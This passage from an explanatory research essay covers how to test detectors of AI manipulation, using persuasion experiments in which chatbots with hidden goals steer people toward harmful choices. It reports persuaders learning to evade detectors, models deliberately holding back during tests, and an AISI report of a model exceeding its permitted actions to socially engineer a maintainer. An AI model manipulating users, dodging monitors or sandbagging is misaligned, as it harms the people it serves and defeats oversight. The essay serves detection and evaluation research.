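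The courtroom experiment also supports the defenders. Without a penalty, training increased the smaller prosecutor's effect on the juror by about 76% and more than doubled the larger prosecutor's. With the penalty, the increases were between 26% and 49%. Some of the remaining increase may have come from legitimate argument, since logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief.

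But a persuader can avoid detection without losing much persuasiveness if the most persuasive method is one that the detectors don't cover. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive strategy was giving facts and evidence, which a detector for guilt or urgency would not flag. Penalising a persuader for using guilt and urgency might then move it towards the method that works best anyway.

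## How to test a detector in persuasion settings

To test a manipulation detector, researchers need conversations that they can label without relying on the detector. Persuasion experiments can supply these fairly easily. Researchers can pick a claim they know to be true or false, ask people how strongly they believe it, let them talk to an AI system for 15 minutes, and ask again. Most other dangerous behaviour, such as sabotaging a power station, is harder to measure because researchers can't let an AI system do it.

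However, none of this measures manipulation directly. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and a persuader can manipulate someone into believing something true. Experiments also leave out anything an ethics committee would not allow, and most last a single session.

### Four ways to label a conversation

Researchers have four main sources of ground truth, meaning the correct labels against which they score a detector. They can check whether the persuader was arguing for a true or a false claim, as in Davidson's training loop. They can give the persuader a hidden incentive and label its messages accordingly. They can ask people to read the messages and judge them. Or they can measure whether participants changed their beliefs or choices. Each source mislabels some conversations:

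| Source of the label | Manipulation it would call harmless | Harmless messages it would call manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| True or false claim | Manipulating someone into a true belief | An honest mistake |
| Hidden incentive | Manipulation that nobody asked for | Replies that ignore the incentive or serve it fairly |
| Human readers | Anything too subtle for them to notice | Anything that merely sounds manipulative |
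| Change in belief or choice | Attempts that fail | Honest arguments that succeed |

The pressing reply to the widow could get a different label from each source. If replies are labelled by truth, it might count as harmless, because closing the line really would delete the greeting. If they are labelled by incentive and the company had told the assistant to keep her paying, it would count as manipulative, and so would every polite mention of the £5 plan. Human readers might disagree about whether it is manipulative. If replies are labelled by outcome, it would count as harmless if she closed the line anyway.

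### Advisers with hidden goals

Hidden incentives are easy for researchers to control. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three GPT-4o advisers in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which Jiang and colleagues cited. The first adviser was neutral. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and its instructions offered 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose any other harmful option and none if they chose the best one. The third had the same hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

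Participants made either financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one of the harmful trackers was cheap to buy but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the customer's budget. Participants rated all four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

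| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a harmful option** | | | |
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Found the adviser helpful** | | | |
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| **Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive** | | | |
| Financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

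The financial figures in the paper's abstract are slightly different but show the same pattern. There, 35.8% of people switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral adviser, and 62.3% did after talking to the adviser with only a hidden goal.

Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. A test set labelled from customers' complaints would still count most of these conversations as harmless. The examples it labelled manipulative would probably be the clumsier ones, since participants making financial decisions more often noticed the adviser with a list of tactics.

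Labelling by outcome would err in the other direction. Some people switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral adviser, so some who switched after talking to a manipulative one might have done so anyway. Judging by the rates in the table, this could be true of nearly half of those who switched on financial decisions and about 30% of those who switched on emotional ones.

The list of tactics made little difference to how many people switched. The adviser with the list mostly tried to make people feel good. It used guilt in only 2.4% of its financial replies and 5.1% of its emotional ones, and urgency in 3% or fewer. Results from a test set of only guilt trips and false deadlines would therefore be a poor guide to how a detector would handle this adviser.

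### Whether detectors can predict a change of mind

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared several existing detection methods with measured changes in belief. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

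The researchers used six versions of the assistant. Four had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful goal, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, and the other two had a goal meant to benefit people. The remaining two versions had no hidden goal. Half of the six versions also drew on the participant's personal profile.

Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. Participants whose assistant had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

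The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects, including those of Wang and colleagues and Sheshanarayana and colleagues. The manipulation scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.02 and 0.04 for those two projects, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with belief change, at 0.14.

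As Shen and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the prompts fail to detect manipulation. Honest conversations also change people's minds, and manipulation doesn't always work. The comparison also ignored which way people's views moved, so someone who moved away from a manipulative assistant's position counted the same as someone who moved toward it.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change itself. Four models read each conversation and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, about the same as the other three models. All four models beat that simple prediction on a measure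 that gives large errors more weight. Information about participants' personalities and backgrounds hardly helped.

A predicted change of mind is therefore a poor substitute for a measured one, and neither says whether the influence was fair.

Human labels also varied in reliability. Two trained annotators read a sample of the conversations and named the same tactic in 55% of 98 replies. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, they scored 0.47 for tactics, 0.61 for how manipulative a conversation was overall and 0.80 for how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden goal. The last two figures come from only 17 conversations.

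### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. The researchers ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other half.

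In the policy conversations, an LLM judge checked replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on participants' policy views, willingness to sign a petition or donations.

In the investment experiments, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences, but not at reversing them or at getting people to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, such instructions made it better at getting people to switch supplements.

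Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't establish that the tactics caused the difference, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

A detector that finds every appeal to guilt could score perfectly at detecting attempted manipulation and still predict poorly which conversations change people's minds. Test results from one country or subject also may not apply to another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in one subject did not predict success in another.

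### Choosing labels for a test set

It seems best to label individual conversations by method and to measure effects separately. Researchers could use hidden incentives to produce likely cases of manipulation, then ask several annotators a narrow question about each one, such as whether the assistant claimed a qualification it didn't have. The annotators should see the assistant's instructions and the facts behind its claims. Cases they disagree on should stay in the test set with a separate label, because removing them would make the test easier than real use.

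The effect of a technique is easier to establish than the effect of a single conversation. Nobody can know what the widow would have done if the assistant had answered differently. But researchers can randomly assign 500 people to an assistant that uses guilt and 500 to one that doesn't, then compare how many in each group keep the line.

Failed attempts at manipulation still belong in the manipulative class. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* points out that an attempt that seems to fail in a test may still create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom the test didn't include.

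### Language models as stand-ins for people

Training a persuader on thousands of conversations with human participants would be too slow and expensive. One proposal is to replace the participants with a weaker language model. Researchers would keep that model fixed and train a stronger one, standing in for a superhuman persuader, to steer their conversations towards a chosen outcome as quickly and reliably as possible.

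The main objection is that the stronger model may find quirks of the weaker model instead of human weaknesses. Suppose the stand-in agrees with any message that ends in "Status: verified". The persuader would learn to add those words to every message. A detector could then get a perfect score by catching the phrase, and we would learn nothing about how well it detects appeals to guilt. A stand-in may also lack weaknesses that people have. It doesn't get tired after an hour on the phone or worry about seeming rude. The person who proposed this method thinks it would probably run into this problem, but considers it the least bad option available.

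*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* also argues that simulations with language models are unrealistic and can't reliably model what people believe. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so a test set built from simulations may contain more obvious manipulation than real conversations do.

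Researchers could reduce the problem by training the persuader against several unrelated language models, discarding any technique that works on only one, and trying the rest on people. If 40 techniques persuade the models and only six of those also persuade human participants, the test set should contain those six. This would still miss techniques that work on people but not on language models, so the search also needs to include some human participants.

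Stand-ins for people are more useful for studying evasion. Whether a detector flags a message doesn't depend on who reads it, so a persuader can find the detector's gaps without talking to real people. Researchers would then need people only to check whether the messages it misses still persuade.

### A test protocol

A convincing test would combine several conditions that existing studies have mostly met one at a time:

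1. Leave some techniques out of training. With ten techniques, developers could train on eight, test on the other two, and repeat with different pairs. They should leave out some topics too, since Srivastav and colleagues' classifiers often failed on new ones.
2. Train a persuader with the detector in the loop, rewarding it for changing people's minds and penalising it for flags. Report how many attempts it had and whether it could see the detector's scores, only its flags, or neither.
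3. Use matched honest persuasion as the harmless class. The same model should argue for the same position, at similar length and to similar people, but with accurate and relevant reasons.
4. Calculate precision at the prevalence expected in real use, not at the 50% typical of test sets.
5. Test whole conversations of several turns, and record whether the first flag came before the person made a decision.
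6. Retrain the detector on what it missed, train fresh persuaders against the new version, and test it on their messages. Repeat for several rounds.
7. Report recall for the worst technique as well as the average.

Matching manipulative replies with harmless persuasive ones matters because a detector can otherwise succeed by telling persuasion from small talk. If the manipulative replies all sell something and the harmless ones all give billing dates, a detector for sales talk would get a perfect score.

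Researchers also need to check the replies they label harmless. Even when Akbulut and colleagues told their model not to deceive anyone, the LLM judge flagged a listed tactic in 8.8% of its policy replies. If researchers had labelled every policy reply harmless, a perfect detector would have seemed to have a false positive rate of 8.8%.

In the adaptive part of the test, miss rates mean little unless researchers also measure persuasion, because a persuader can avoid every flag by saying nothing persuasive. The most useful result would be how many more people the trained persuader can persuade than an honest one while the detector is running. Suppose honest replies persuade 20 customers in 100 to keep a line. The detector's misses may not matter much if the trained persuader convinces 22, but they do if it convinces 45.

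Testing a retrained detector against new persuaders matters because the previous one may have settled into patterns that the detector now recognises. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest using persuaders with different training histories, since a detector that works against one kind may fail against another.

The technique a detector catches least often matters because an adaptive persuader can switch to it, as the phone company's assistant did when the detectors covered only guilt. But small samples can make the lowest recall look worse than it is. If the true recall is 90% for all ten techniques and researchers test each one on 50 conversations, the lowest of the ten results will typically be around 83% by chance. Researchers should therefore retest the technique with the lowest recall on new conversations before reporting its result.

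### How many harmless conversations a test needs

A detector meant for services where manipulation is rare needs a very low false positive rate, and demonstrating one takes a large sample. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless conversations is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers need enough conversations that a detector with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

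0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So testers need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. If they decide beforehand to allow one false alarm, they need about 4,700, and if they allow two, about 6,300. They can't set the limit after seeing the results, because they could then keep adding conversations until the detector happened to pass.

A good detector could easily fail the smallest version of this test. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 conversations. A test that uses 20,000 conversations and allows up to 12 false alarms has about the same standard of proof, but it raises that detector's chance of passing to 79%.

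The calculation counts conversations rather than messages. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of replies and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of ten-reply conversations. The conversations must also be independent, so 3,000 variations on ten prompts would not be enough.

Participants' pay need not be a serious obstacle for a large company. Shen and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, so 3,000 conversations would cost $12,000. A company could also run the detector on its existing customer conversations and have people review only the flagged ones. These conversations are probably easier to classify than matched honest persuasion, so a careful developer would report the false-alarm rate for each.

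### Persuaders that hold back

A persuader might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which Davidson saw as a risk to his scheme. The detector would then look better than it is, because it would face only the persuader's weaker techniques. No published study appears to have checked for this in a persuasion experiment.

A test can also understate a model's ability even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Linch compares two estimates of GPT-4o's persuasiveness. When OpenAI had contractors rate its written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit forum. In the covert experiment on the same forum, it ranked at about the 98th. The two studies measured different things, and the covert accounts lied about who they were, but the gap suggests that a single laboratory score can be well below what a model can do.

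Researchers could suspect that a new model is holding back if it persuades people less than its weaker predecessor. They could also suspect this if its results jump after brief training on another model's successful conversations, since the training may have released an ability it already had. To test their own methods, researchers could train one copy of a model to hold back and ask colleagues who don't know which copy is which to identify it.

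Training a persuader against the detector should help, because it rewards the persuader for using its best techniques. But training can only reinforce techniques the model tries, and none of these checks would reliably expose a model that consistently held back its best ones.

### Consent and debriefing

People can't give fully informed consent to an experiment on hidden influence, because telling them about the influence would change the result. Researchers usually ask for consent first and explain the details afterwards. Shen and colleagues told participants that they were withholding some information, avoided extreme or illegal topics, and revealed the assistant's hidden goal at the end. Akbulut and colleagues invited people to give part of a bonus to a non-profit that didn't exist, then explained the deception with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

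Protecting participants also limits what a test can show. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. The exclusion was a reasonable precaution, but it would have ruled out a widow in treatment for depression, who might be especially easy to manipulate. Even if a detector passed every test on healthy volunteers, we wouldn't know how well it works for people like her.

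Repeated rounds are also harder to review, because each is meant to produce a persuader that is better at getting past the detector. A committee that approves the first round can't be sure what participants in the fifth will face. Researchers could start each round with a small group and stop if the effects exceed an agreed limit. They could also ask participants to rate their beliefs again after the debriefing, and a week later, to check whether the influence has worn off.

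### Whether laboratory results carry over to the world

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about how much laboratory experiments on persuasion reveal about real influence. Tadepalli argues that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside the lab, a canvasser or a social media account first has to get people's attention.

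Tadepalli's evidence comes mainly from the US midterm elections in November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it from Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign sent chatbot messages to voters, and 1.7% replied. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or at most 34 of every 10,000 people contacted. He adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations reached a significant audience.

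The election results are weak evidence about conversation, because people can't converse with an advertisement and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The reply rates are more informative, and suggest that starting a conversation is the hard part. This is consistent with AI being very persuasive once someone is listening. Simon similarly thinks that AI companies' models may be good at persuasion, but that this ability may be hard to turn into influence.

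There are some signs of AI influence outside experiments. AISI cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It also reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity problem went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI notes that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

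Tadepalli's argument applies less to an assistant that people choose to consult. The widow contacted the phone company herself, has to deal with its assistant to close the line, and may well trust what it tells her about her account. In these respects, her situation is closer to a laboratory experiment than to an unwanted text message from a campaign. But unlike a participant in an experiment, she has her own money at stake and can ask her family before deciding.

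A company could test a detector's recall on real conversations without manipulating anyone new. It could randomly assign some customers to its existing assistant and others to a version with no sales goal and instructions to mention every free option. If more customers of the existing assistant kept paying and later regretted it, the company would have evidence of real harm. Investigators could then check what share of those customers' conversations the detector had flagged and compare it with the detector's recall in the laboratory.
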